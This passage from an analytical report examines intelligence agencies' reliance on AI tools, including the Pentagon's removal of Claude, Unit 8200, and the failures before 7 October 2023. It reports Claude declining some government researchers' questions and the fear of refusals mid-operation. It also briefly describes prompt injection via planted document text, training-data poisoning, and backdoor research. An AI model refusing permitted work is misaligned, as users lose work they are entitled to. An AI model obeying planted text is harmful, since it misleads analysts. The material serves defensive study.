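On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But people familiar with the matter said staff had still been using Claude the week before for intelligence gathering, analysis and operations against Iran. Several also said it was embedded in Maven. The BBC's report, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, is hard to reconcile with Michael's account. Perhaps Maven's main functions had moved while some applications built on the platform still used Claude. Michael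 had an obvious reason to present the change as smooth. The BBC's sources, many of them anonymous, included contractors and former officials who had worked closely with the Pentagon on AI. Neither side gave usage figures.

By the Pentagon's dates, removal took 220 days, 39 more than Hegseth had allowed. Lauren Kahn, who co-wrote the paper on the nine-country aircraft experiment and once worked in the Pentagon, told the BBC that the delay showed "these things are not just plug and play". Removal ran late even though the Pentagon had chosen the date itself, kept the old service running in the meantime and could buy from several rivals.

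Removing a model is also easier than replacing it with one that works as well. Michael, an official who wanted the change, said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Those comments concern preference and speed, and the Pentagon has published no test of whether the new models make more or fewer mistakes on the same intelligence.

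Switching to a new model can also cause failures that go unnoticed. Analysts who worked with Claude for a year or more may have learned which kinds of summary to distrust. Those habits may not suit a model that makes different mistakes, and nothing on the screen would warn them of this.

### What the courts have decided

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company brought two cases, which had opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under one of the laws. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that she had concluded it was unlawful retaliation.

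The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, defines a supply-chain risk more broadly. A law-firm summary, Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, explains that this law covers acts by "any person", while the one Lin considered refers to sabotage by an "adversary". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the government did not have to show hostile intent, but the dissenting judge thought it did.

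Much of the majority's reasoning concerned dependence. The government pointed to researchers at one agency whose questions Claude had declined to answer, and to a possible military operation that Anthropic had called a breach of its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon feared loss of life if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and that the court found this fear reasonable. Such a refusal withdraws the tool for one task without notice, though the analyst would see it happen.

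The evidence that Anthropic could interfere deliberately was weaker. The government abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. The court also counted the refusals, although Anthropic had later resolved them. Any company that trains and updates a model has the same influence, so the argument could also apply to Anthropic's replacements.

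Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government urged the full court on 18 November to refuse. Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court acts, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its systems and contracts, while Lin's ruling blocks the broader restrictions. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon would not have to buy from it again.

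### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In Anthropic's case the customer ended the service, but a supplier can also end it. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some of the cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Microsoft opened a review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He said that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. For the review, the company relied on its own business records and did not look at the customer's data. It continued its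 other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

Unit 8200 seems to have been ready. The Guardian reported that the recordings amounted to as much as 8,000 terabytes and that the unit appeared to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, about seven weeks before Microsoft acted. Copying 8,000 terabytes would take about 74 days over a dedicated line at 10 gigabits a second, or about a week at 100 gigabits a second. If the report is right, the unit had either a very fast connection or less data to move.

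Besides moving the recordings, the agency would have had to replace any search or translation software that ran on Azure. An agency with seven weeks' warning and a rival cloud provider can manage that, but one that learned of the decision on the day it took effect could have lost access to both its archive and the tools for searching it.

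## Failures when adversaries evade the tools, and the attack of October 2023

Adversaries can learn to evade a tool by changing their behaviour or appearance so that it fails to detect them or misclassifies them. The tool still works as designed, so technicians find no fault in it. Evasion does the most harm to the offices that rely most on a tool, because adversaries have no reason to hide from one that isn't used.

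### Four ways past a tool

An adversary can leave the monitored channel. A commander who suspects that an agency is listening to his phone can send a courier instead. A program that scores messages won't detect his silence because it has no message to score, but an analyst who reads the remaining traffic might notice that he has stopped calling.

An adversary can also evade a tool by looking ordinary. SKYNET scored Pakistani phones by travel and habits, so a courier who travelled like his neighbours would have received a similar score. His records would still be in the database, but an analyst would find them only by looking through millions of low-scoring phones.

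Decoys instead give the tool false targets to find. The other side wastes a missile on a dummy tank, or at least some of a reviewer's time. Enough decoys can also lead a manager to raise the alert threshold, and the tool then stops flagging some real targets.

Finally, an adversary can corrupt the data. Misleading examples planted in a model's training data can distort its output on everything it processes later. An adversary might also add text to a single document to mislead a model asked to summarise it. An analyst who reads only the summary will not see the added text, which they might well have noticed in the document itself.

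In each case, a person looking through unflagged material might notice that something is wrong, but when a tool chooses what analysts see, nobody looks through that material. Evasion also makes old test results misleading. A detector that found 90% of the vehicles in last year's pictures may find far fewer once the vehicles' owners know about it, but the manual will still list the 90% figure.

### What a tool's silence is worth

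Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a neighbouring force is preparing an attack this week at 5%. Her tool flags real preparations 90% of the time and raises a false alarm in 5% of quiet weeks. This week it flags nothing. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that an attack is coming anyway:

(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.55%

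The silence has cut the risk about ninefold, and she can reasonably turn to other work.

Now suppose that the adversary has found out how the tool works, and that it catches his preparations only 10% of the time. The same silence gives:

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 4.7%

She has learned almost nothing. If she still believes the tool catches 90%, she will underestimate the danger by a factor of nearly nine. If she thinks there is an even chance that he has found out, her estimate is 2.7%, still about five times the figure she gets by assuming 90%.

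A tool's silence can even be a sign of an attack. If the adversary suppresses all detectable activity, including the routine activity that sometimes sets off false alarms, the tool is certain to stay silent before an attack, whereas it might raise a false alarm in an ordinary week. Silence then raises the probability of an attack slightly, to 5.2%. Adding more tools won't help much if the adversary has hidden from all of them in the same way.

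The analyst can't tell from her screen which of these figures applies. Because the tool can't judge what the adversary knows, she has to do that herself.

### Nuclear tests, dummy tanks and Marines

In 1995 American satellites spotted preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. American diplomats used the evidence to press India to stop, which showed India what the satellites could see. Before the tests of May 1998, Indian engineers did much of the work at night and kept the site looking as it usually did. The explosions took Washington by surprise. David Jeremiah, a retired admiral who reviewed the failure for the CIA, put much of the blame on an assumption that India's new government would not do what it had promised its voters. American newspapers also reported that a satellite had photographed signs of the test hours beforehand, but that analysts saw the pictures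 only afterwards. If so, the concealment was imperfect and succeeded partly because analysts did not look at the pictures in time.

During NATO's bombing campaign in Kosovo in 1999, Yugoslav forces hid real tanks and set out decoys. NATO first claimed to have destroyed about 120 tanks, then lowered the figure to 93. In 2000 Newsweek reported that an unpublished US Air Force survey had found only 14. The Yugoslavs may have towed some wrecks away before anyone could count them, so decoys may not account for the whole gap.

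The pilots and analysts in Kosovo were human, but in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a Pentagon test of an automated detector. Engineers spent six days training it to recognise Marines walking about, then asked eight of them to approach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Some somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a tree. The detector had learned only what Marines normally look like, so it missed men whom any bystander would have seen at once.

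Models have improved greatly since then, but researchers can still mislead them. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported an image classifier that correctly classified about 74% of deliberately altered test pictures, a record at the time, and estimated that human accuracy would level off at around 90%. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences meant to stop malicious text from hijacking language models. They adapted their attacks to each defence and beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the designers had reported almost no successful attacks. An agency that tests its summariser only against older attacks could similarly overestimate how well it resists new ones.

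In the same month, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that about 250 planted documents could give a language model a hidden fault. The number hardly changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The fault was harmless, since it only made the models produce gibberish after a particular phrase, and all the models tested were small by current standards. Agencies have not said publicly whether anyone has tried this on their own models.

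### The night of 6 October 2023

At 6:29 a.m. on Saturday 7 October 2023, Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel. According to Israeli military figures in JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*, about 5,500 attackers crossed through 114 breaches in the border fence, under cover of 3,889 rockets. They killed about 1,200 people and seized 251 hostages.

Israel had some of the world's most advanced surveillance pointed at Gaza, but no alert went out before the attack of October 2023. Journalists, officials and investigators have offered five explanations: a system in Unit 8200 broke down the night before, the unit had neglected a model built to warn of an invasion, it had stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios, Hamas deceived Israel, and officers dismissed warnings that their own analysts had written.

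The table below mostly follows the fullest public timetable of the night, in El Balad's *ليلة العمى.. تحقيق إسرائيلي يكشف كيف فشلت أجهزة الاستخبارات*, an Arabic summary of an investigation by the Israeli journalist Avi Issacharoff. The 3:55 entry comes from Berman's *Netanyahu’s ex-military secretary lays out intel received in hours before Oct. 7*, and the 4:30 entry from Michigan Public (2025), which summarised an inquiry by Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service.

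| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:22 | Officers in Unit 8200 find that an important collection and warning system is not working |
| About midnight | About 45 Israeli SIM cards are active in Gaza and have begun contacting one another |
| About 2:00 | Hamas's rocket commander moves to an emergency footing, but nobody reads the email that reports it |
| 3:06 | Shin Bet sends other agencies a formal warning about the SIM cards |
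| 3:15 | A technician sets out to repair the system |
| 3:55 | The prime minister's military secretary's office receives a message that repeatedly describes the signs as routine |
| 4:30 | Shin Bet's chief briefs his deputies, and a small team goes south |
| 5:00 or 5:30 | The system works again |
| 6:29 | The attack begins |

The SIM cards mattered because they would give Hamas's fighters a reliable phone connection inside Israel.

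### The system that broke down

Israel's Channel 12 first reported the fault, and Israel National News, relaying its report, wrote that the unit called in specialist soldiers from home and had the system running again at 5:00. A senior official said the call went out immediately, but another source said the soldiers arrived only after 3:00. El Balad reported that the base had no technician, that the one on call was hard to reach on a Friday night and arrived after 5:00, and that repairs took until 5:30. In both accounts, the system was down for more than five and a half hours. It then had to reconstruct what it had missed, and the attack began before it finished.

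Nobody has published what the system collected. JNS's *Critical IDF intel systems were down on morning of Oct. 7* notes that military censorship limited what Channel 12 could reveal. It quotes an unnamed former intelligence official who said a working system would very probably have produced "dramatic information". He may be right, but outsiders can't check the claim without knowing what the system monitored.

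The accounts also conflict on who knew about the fault. Unit 8200's commander said that word of it had reached the heads of military intelligence, the army and Shin Bet. A senior intelligence official told colleagues that he had received no such report. El Balad says that the head of the army's Southern Command knew but some other officials didn't. A failed system produces no reports whether or not an attack is coming, so an officer who didn't know about the fault could have taken the lack of reports as a sign that no attack was coming.

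### The alert model and the radios

After the 2014 war in Gaza, Unit 8200, Shin Bet and the army's Gaza Division built a model to warn when Hamas was about to invade. According to The Times of Israel's *Military Intelligence alert system poorly maintained in lead up to October 7*, another account of Channel 12's reporting, the model raised the alarm when several warning signs occurred together. Former officials said it had rarely failed under Unit 8200's previous commander. One of them said it was out of order most of the time under Yossi Sariel, who led the unit in 2023, and Sariel had tried to shut it down because it was hard to run and maintain. An officer dissuaded him, saying it would be unfair to the people living near Gaza.

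These sources are also unnamed, and some may have had grudges. The IDF's reply defended Sariel's record but did not address whether the model worked. It is unclear whether this model was the system that failed on 6 October. If it was, two of the five explanations describe the same tool, which decayed and then stopped working. The security consultant Jacob Rimer writes in Ynetnews' *October 7 failure* that another critical system was off that night for the Sukkot holiday, but he gives no source.

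The officers on duty that night considered each sign separately and found a harmless reason for it. The model was designed to prevent that mistake by looking for several signs at once, though the officers could have explained away its alarm as well.

Israel stopped monitoring Hamas's handheld radios by choice, not because of a fault. JNS's *IDF stopped monitoring Hamas handheld radios, among other intel failures*, citing the New York Times, reports that Unit 8200 stopped listening to them about a year before the attack because it judged this a "waste of effort". Hamas therefore did not have to stop using the radios to avoid being overheard. Soldiers later found the same radios on dead attackers.

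It is harder to say what monitoring the radios would have revealed. Fighters carried them during the attack but may not have discussed the plan on them beforehand. Hamas told only dozens of operatives on the Friday afternoon, hundreds by the evening and thousands overnight, so most of the useful traffic may have come in the last few hours. The attack came at dawn on a Saturday, when the unit may not have been listening. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for an American defence research institute, cites press reports that in 2021 the unit reduced its staff on Gaza and stopped collecting intelligence there overnight and at weekends.

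The IDF's inquiry supports the broader point better than the anonymous accounts do. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that Unit 8200 had for years followed Hamas's senior leaders and, as a policy, ignored its junior commanders and fighters. Investigators found that the unit had no location data even while thousands of the attackers' phones and radios were operating inside Israel. Even a perfect tool would have missed those fighters if no one had used it to track them.

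### Deception

The IDF concluded that Hamas had deceived Israel for years. Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025) quotes the IDF's finding that Hamas "systematically employed deception tactics" that reinforced what Israel already believed. Ynetnews' *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* reports that Hamas publicly sought a ceasefire while secretly preparing to break through the border.

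Some of this resembles the second form of evasion, looking ordinary. Hamas had switched on Israeli SIM cards before, during exercises. Shin Bet discounted the new activations partly because a similar number of cards had been switched on at the same time the year before. Hamas fighters had also drilled near the fence so often that another drill attracted little attention. Hamas may have repeated these activities to make them look harmless, or simply because an army has to practise, but the effect on Israeli analysts was the same either way.

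Violent protests had taken place at the fence every Friday that summer, but Friday 6 October was quiet. One duty intelligence officer told investigators that he had nothing to put in his daily report. Some commanders had brought their children to the base for the holiday. The calm had an innocent explanation, because Egypt and Qatar had brokered an understanding a week earlier that ended the protests. But a force that wanted no trouble before an invasion would also have kept quiet, so the calm was very weak evidence of safety.

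Ynetnews reports that Yaron Finkelman told a classified meeting in July 2022 that Hamas could surprise Israel only if it disguised its preparations as a drill or if Israel misread why Hamas's forces were on alert. By October 2023, Finkelman led Southern Command. On the night before the attack, officers attributed the signs to a drill or to Hamas's fear of an Israeli strike, and Finkelman and the army's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, decided not to raise the alert level.

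The evidence that Hamas used deception is good because it doesn't depend on one anonymous witness, although an army that has suffered a disaster has a motive to describe its enemy as exceptionally cunning. But Hamas mostly misled people about its intentions, and the software that picked up the SIM cards reported them correctly.

Hamas attacked the border sensors much more directly. The fence carried cameras, sensors and remote-controlled guns. Hamas used drones to drop explosives on the guns and communications masts. Surviving soldiers said their screens went dark at almost the same second.

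### The warnings that analysts wrote

Israel had a copy of the attack plan, which the IDF called "Jericho Wall". The document was about 40 pages long and described an attack on a Jewish holiday or sabbath, in which drones would knock out cameras before fighters raided villages and bases. Hanauer and Connell write that the October 2023 attack followed it almost exactly. Ynetnews says that a version reached Israeli intelligence in 2018, while most accounts say Israel first had it in 2022. In July 2022 the Gaza Division's intelligence officer told senior commanders that such an invasion was the gravest threat facing Israel's defences, but senior officials thought Hamas couldn't carry it out.

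In July 2023 a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200 reported that several battalions of Hamas's elite force were training twice a week to seize Israeli villages, and wrote that this was a plan to start a war. A sergeant in the unit, known publicly only as V., emailed senior intelligence officers about a week before the attack to warn that Hamas had practised the Jericho Wall plan and could execute it when the order came. A lieutenant colonel had replied to V.'s warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me."

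The unit also wrote a report on Hamas's raid training that said the group planned to take between 200 and 250 hostages. *Israeli Intelligence Misses Again* (Harding, 2024) compares two accounts of what happened to the report. Junior officers said they had flagged it and their superiors ignored them. Sources in the IDF told the broadcaster Kan that the unit had drawn no clear conclusions and had not sent the report to the highest ranks. On 1 October a junior officer in the Gaza Division noticed its importance but discussed it only with people at lower levels. In both accounts, the unit had collected the intelligence, but the warning did not reach the people who could act on it.

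A Shin Bet informant in Gaza also warned of an attack around the end of September. His managers considered him credible but did not pass the report up, reasoning that if an attack were close, more intelligence would arrive. They treated the absence of further reports as evidence against the one they had, even though Israel had cut its coverage of Gaza and Hamas was trying to hide its plans.

So much material arrived that night that a single message was easy to overlook. Avi Gil, then the prime minister's military secretary, told Channel 12 that thousands of documents reached the relevant offices each day. His aide read the 3:55 message, saw the words "routine" and "not unusual" in it several times, and let Gil sleep, following the judgement of the people who had written it.

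### If the tools had worked

Perhaps the best way to compare the explanations is by how much notice each source of warning could have given. The right-hand column below is an estimate of what commanders could have done with that time.

| Source of warning | Possible notice | What it could have allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The Jericho Wall plan | More than a year | New defences, more troops and renewed collection on Hamas |
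| The emails and the report on raid training | One to several weeks | Recalling units and checking the warnings against other sources |
| The system that broke down | At most about seven hours | Waking soldiers, cancelling leave and getting aircraft ready |
| The border sensors | Minutes | Taking cover |

Seven hours would have helped the Gaza Division a great deal. It had 671 soldiers on duty over the holiday, about one for every eight attackers, and 157 of them died. But the system could have helped only if it had been monitoring the right people, had shown something clearer than the signs officers had already dismissed, and had reached someone willing to act. There is no public evidence for the first two conditions, and the events of the night are strong evidence against the third. By morning, Israeli intelligence had detected the SIM cards, movements by rocket units, changes in Hamas's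 anti-tank forces, and its military chief, Mohammed Deif, going into an underground shelter. According to Ynetnews' *October 7*, officers assessed these signs individually.

Gershon Hacohen, a retired Israeli general, thinks more warnings would have changed nothing. He told Arutz Sheva (*גרשון הכהן לערוץ 7*) that alerts are useless to people who misunderstand their enemy, and that only two posts on the border were ready for a fight. He may well be right about a warning that arrived at 5:30 in the morning, but his claim goes too far for one given weeks ahead, since commanders could have added posts.

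The IDF's inquiry into the night, however, found that an alert would probably have gone out if one authority had seen all the information, and that the alert might at least have disrupted the invasion. Different officers had received different parts of it, partly because the army was anxious to protect its sources. Nobody briefed the head of the air force.

Looking at the longer period, Hanauer and Connell similarly conclude that Israel could probably have prevented or greatly limited the attack if officials had analysed, shared and acted on the intelligence they already had. The dismissed warnings are therefore the strongest of the five explanations. Deception made the warnings easier to dismiss, and gaps in collection left them without supporting evidence. The fault may have removed a last chance to change commanders' minds, but it seems unlikely to have been the main cause.

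### What the inquiries found

The IDF released the first results of its internal investigations in February 2025. Their central finding was that the military had fundamentally misunderstood Hamas, according to NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). A summary by the Center for Israel Education (2025) also lists excessive reliance on technological surveillance. Investigators blamed the failures of the night itself on fixed assumptions and the lack of an orderly assessment. Ynetnews' account of that inquiry doesn't mention the broken system, either because investigators thought it unimportant or because they could not discuss it in public.

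A second panel, led by the retired general Sami Turgeman, then reviewed the earlier inquiries. In November 2025 it named six main causes, including a mistaken view of Hamas and a "lack of engagement" with the Jericho Wall plan (Israel Today, 2025). According to Ynetnews, it also found that investigators had often lacked expertise, that important inquiries had focused too narrowly on particular hours, and that agencies had barely coordinated. Sariel complained that the IDF's inquiry had missed the root causes, as Yehoshua reported in *October 7 was not an accident*.

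A third panel, led by another retired general, Roni Numa, examined how the military had handled the plan. Its mandate did not extend to politicians (Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*). In October 2026 the IDF declared its investigations complete, and its new chief of staff gave V., by then a chief warrant officer, a certificate of appreciation for "intellectual courage" (JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026)).

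In all of these inquiries, the military investigated itself. Three years after the attack, Israel still had no state commission with the power to examine the government and every agency together. Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, reports critics' fears that evidence will be lost and testimony muddled because of the delay. Censors cleared the news about Deif's shelter only in late 2026 and are still releasing details, so the public account of the broken system could change. For now, the evidence is strongest on the warnings and the policy on whom to track, because it comes from documents and official findings. The claims about the neglected model come almost entirely from unnamed former officials.

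### Bad use of technology, or too much of it

Rimer argues that commanders misused good technology, ignoring their systems' output because they believed that Hamas was deterred. He would keep the tools and give senior officers more technical training. Yitzhak Ben-Israel, a retired general who helped build Israel's cyber defences, similarly told The Jerusalem Post that Unit 8200 had done its job as a collection unit by gathering the key facts about the plan and passing them to the analysts responsible for judging them.

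Other insiders think the technology changed the people who used it. Former Unit 8200 officials told the same newspaper that analysts had got lost in huge volumes of data and that the unit had become too dependent on technology. They also said many analysts worked from finished reports and were cut off from the original material. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports that, as events unfolded, Numa blamed reliance on technology for an intelligence disaster. *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026), an Israeli analyst's comparison with the surprise attack of 1973, criticises trusting technology over understanding the enemy's culture.

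The official record gives this view some support. The IDF found that deep knowledge of Hamas's language, culture, religion and history had declined among both collectors and researchers. Rimer himself complains about growing reliance on automatic translation, which he thinks can help signals intelligence but should not be its main support. Israel also had fewer informants in Gaza than ever, and in December 2021 it had closed the military unit that monitored Arabic social media.

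But the new technology did not necessarily cause the decline. Israel lost informants largely because it withdrew from Gaza in 2005, Hamas took over two years later, and few Gazans could then enter Israel to work. Israeli leaders also shifted staff and money to covering Iran, Lebanon and the West Bank, and might have done so whatever tools they had. No published figures show how many linguists translation software replaced, or whether the remaining ones got worse at their jobs.

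The warnings also complicate the argument about lost skill, because V. and the women who watched the border cameras understood what Hamas was doing. The loss may have mattered more among the senior officers who had to decide whether the scenario in a sergeant's email was imaginary, and who perhaps knew Hamas mainly through reports.

The clearest evidence of dependence comes from the Gaza border fence. It cost more than a billion dollars, and senior officers believed that its sensors and remote-controlled guns allowed them to station fewer soldiers behind it. On the day of the attack, Israel had 35 battalions in the West Bank and three on the Gaza border. Hanauer and Connell could not establish whether the IDF had ever made plans in case the sensors failed.

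## Whether dependence can be avoided, and what safeguards do

Israel could have stationed more soldiers behind its border fence, but many intelligence officials and contractors think an agency with too much data has no such alternative to software. Their argument, pieced together from what different people say, runs roughly as follows.

1. Agencies collect more than their analysts can examine. Whitworth, when he led NGA, said that the agency had more data than any other in the American intelligence community and needed help, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*.
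2. The unexamined data holds valuable intelligence. Barnett Koven of Accenture Federal Services, speaking in ChinaTalk's *The Manhattan Project, Take Two*, a podcast episode that his company sponsored, said that the State Department sends about 3,000 cables a day. He called them "chock-full of insights" that nobody can absorb.
3. Only software can process it all. Cardillo made this point with his eight million analysts, and Whitworth said people need the humility to accept AI's help.
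4. People cannot check the software's work at that volume. The defence contractor Leidos warns in Leidos' *Know, Control, Prove* (2026) that the queue becomes a bottleneck if a person has to approve every decision.
5. Agencies must therefore depend on the software. Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025), in *Emergent Intelligence*, an article by two CIA strategists and a retired colleague, argue that agencies must change how they work with AI or risk being outpaced by more adaptable adversaries.

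### Collecting less

Koven's cables show that overload sometimes results from a staffing decision. At five minutes each, 3,000 cables would take 250 hours to read, a day's work for about 31 people. None of them would know what was in all 3,000, so the search software Koven's team built would still be useful. But a foreign ministry could afford to have somebody read every cable, while NGA could not do the same with its images.

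Agencies also choose how much to collect, and some of what they have collected has been worth little. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) examined NSA's bulk collection of American phone records and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. NSA shut down a narrower replacement, which cost about $100 million between 2015 and 2019 and, according to a later PCLOB study, led to one significant investigation.

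Other reviews support collecting widely. Anderson, who later assessed the Manchester reviews, examined the British agencies' bulk powers in 2016 and found the operational case for bulk interception proven. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2015 that no software could fully replace bulk collection. If someone becomes a suspect today, only stored data can show whom he contacted last year. The value of unexamined data therefore varies greatly by source, and agencies have to demonstrate it for each one.

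NSA had its own dispute about this around 2000. William Binney and a small team there had built ThinThread, a program that examined phone and internet traffic at the point of interception, used patterns of contact to pick out what might matter, and discarded the rest. It encrypted Americans' identities until a court allowed analysts to see them. Michael Hayden, the agency's director, instead chose Trailblazer, a much larger system that contractors would build. He told the Senate in 2005 that Trailblazer was several hundred million dollars over budget and years late, and NSA abandoned it the next year.

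Binney argued that collecting too much data overwhelms analysts. Hayden wrote in his 2016 memoir, *Playing to the Edge*, that his technical experts found parts of ThinThread elegant but thought it would not work at NSA's scale. The Pentagon's inspector general audited ThinThread and Trailblazer after Binney and others complained, and in 2004 sided largely with the critics, finding that NSA was using its resources inefficiently. ThinThread never ran on all of NSA's traffic, so Trailblazer's failure does not prove that ThinThread would have succeeded.

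ThinThread would have reduced overload, but it would also have made NSA more dependent on software in one respect. If a program selects data at the point of interception and keeps nothing else, its misses are permanent, and nobody can check a sample of what it discarded. Collecting less still means deciding what to leave out, and only software can do that at the volume of modern communications. The claim that software has to process the data is therefore the hardest of the five to dispute, although a simple index is much easier to understand and test than a model that produces scores.

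### Checking a sample

People who can't check all of a tool's output can still estimate how often it is wrong by checking a random sample. Suppose a program labels a million messages a day and an analyst checks 200 of the labels at random, which takes nearly seven hours at two minutes each. If 5% of labels are normally wrong, she will find about 10 errors, or about 20 if a fault doubles the error rate. An office that investigated whenever she found 17 or more would have about a four-in-five chance of noticing the fault on its first day, and would also investigate on about one in 40 days without a fault.

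Checking a random sample would take the same work even if the program labelled a billion messages, because the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the size of the sample. Sampling the discarded messages to estimate how many relevant ones the program missed takes far longer, because so few of the discarded messages are relevant.

Sampling is almost useless for finding a single decisive message. A sample of 200 has a 1 in 5,000 chance of including a particular message out of a million, and the analyst would have to read half a million for an even chance. A tool could pass its checks every day for a year and still discard the only warning of an attack. An agency can plant realistic warnings to see whether the tool flags them, as airport scanners insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags, but these tests cover only the kinds of warning somebody has thought of.

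A sample cannot justify an individual decision either, because deciding whether to bomb a particular house requires evidence about that house. The Israeli officers checked several hundred names and put Lavender's accuracy at 90%, but their check could not show which of the other names were wrong.

Critics who say human review at high volume is review in name only can cite the 20-second checks those officers described. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that automation bias replaces commanders' judgement with deference. Hurried review of every output may also be a poor use of time. Checking 10,000 outputs at 20 seconds each takes about 56 hours. In the same time, reviewers could spend ten minutes on each of about 330 outputs, enough to estimate a 10% error rate to within about three percentage points.

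Leidos proposes that software should carry out low-risk, reversible actions alone and wait for a person's approval before serious ones. This is sensible for actions, and Whitworth likewise said that warning, targeting and the safety of navigation may need a person to double-check the model. But discarding a message looks routine and harmless, so such a system would probably never refer a wrongly discarded message to a person.

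In *Judgment Under Tempo*, published in the CIA's journal, US naval intelligence analyst Justin Edmondson argues that platforms which reward speed can gradually make deep understanding harder to sustain. He adds that this pressure rarely shows up as immediate error, so an office's error rate could stay steady while its analysts understood their subject less each year.

### How much dependence is necessary

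Intelligence work involves some dependence whatever tools an agency uses. *AI and Expertise*, another essay in the CIA's journal, by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a form of delegation in which decision-makers rely on an intelligence service to observe the world and interpret what it observes. A president cannot check the intercepts behind a briefing any more than an analyst can read a million messages. But a president can ask the briefer how she knows and hold her agency responsible if she was careless. An agency that delegates to software needs some substitute for that questioning.

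The argument supports using software to select and sort, but it doesn't show that an agency has to give up all ability to do the work by hand. The earlier office, which receives 4,000 items an hour and has 20 analysts, could require that a person always read 200 of those items, such as images of the airfields from which an attack would come. At a minute each, four practised analysts could cover them by hand. The office would have to choose these items by source rather than by the tool's score, or a fault in the tool would affect the list too. In an outage the office would still lose most of its output, but it could keep watching the airfields.

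The CIA may end up with fewer analysts to fall back on if its algorithmic tools fail. Ellis said in September 2026 that he wanted "a minimal workforce" with more technical skill within five years, according to MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*. But he also said the agency was meeting its hiring goals and taking on its largest class of operations officers in 20 years, so he might not be planning immediate cuts.

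### The cost of caution

CIA leaders seem to regard hesitation as the greater danger. In *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, said it could not wait for a risk-free approach because none exists. Ellis thinks superior technology will decide the competition with China. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that, given the rapid progress of generative AI, the agencies could become obsolete unless they change. CSIS's *The Analytic Edge* also describes rapid adoption as vital to keeping an advantage over rivals.

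Caution has already had one drawback. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) criticised managers for banning generative AI or limiting it to narrow uses such as summarising documents. It correctly predicted that these uses would lag far behind what later systems could do, as models have improved greatly since then.

The important items an agency misses while it waits to adopt a tool also matter. If an office can open only a fifth of its items and picks them at random, it finds about a fifth of the important ones. A filter with 60% recall would find three times as many, so another year of testing would mean another year of avoidable misses. An agency that refuses a mediocre tool may easily be worse off than one that depends on it.

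However, the safeguards need not take long. The daily check of 200 labels occupies one analyst. None of these advocates measures an advantage an agency has lost through caution. The threat from rivals is also a reason to keep alternatives to a tool, because rivals learn to evade it. War on the Rocks' *Automating the Action Officer*, an essay by a former Pentagon and White House staff officer, warns that too little automation leaves an agency's processes archaic, while too much weakens its staff's critical thinking and breaks the chain of human accountability.

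### Labels on machine-made products

Agencies and researchers have proposed many safeguards, and each addresses a different failure.

| Safeguard | What it can help prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on machine-made products | Readers assuming that a person checked them | The software misses something |
| Analytic standards | Judgements with unexplained sources or confidence | The analyst never sees the best source |
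| Audits and repeated tests | A silent failure that lasts for months | The tool discards one rare, decisive item |
| Records of prompts and AI suggestions | Confusion about who contributed what | Nobody reads the records |
| Judging before seeing the tool's answer | Automation bias | The tool never passes the item on |
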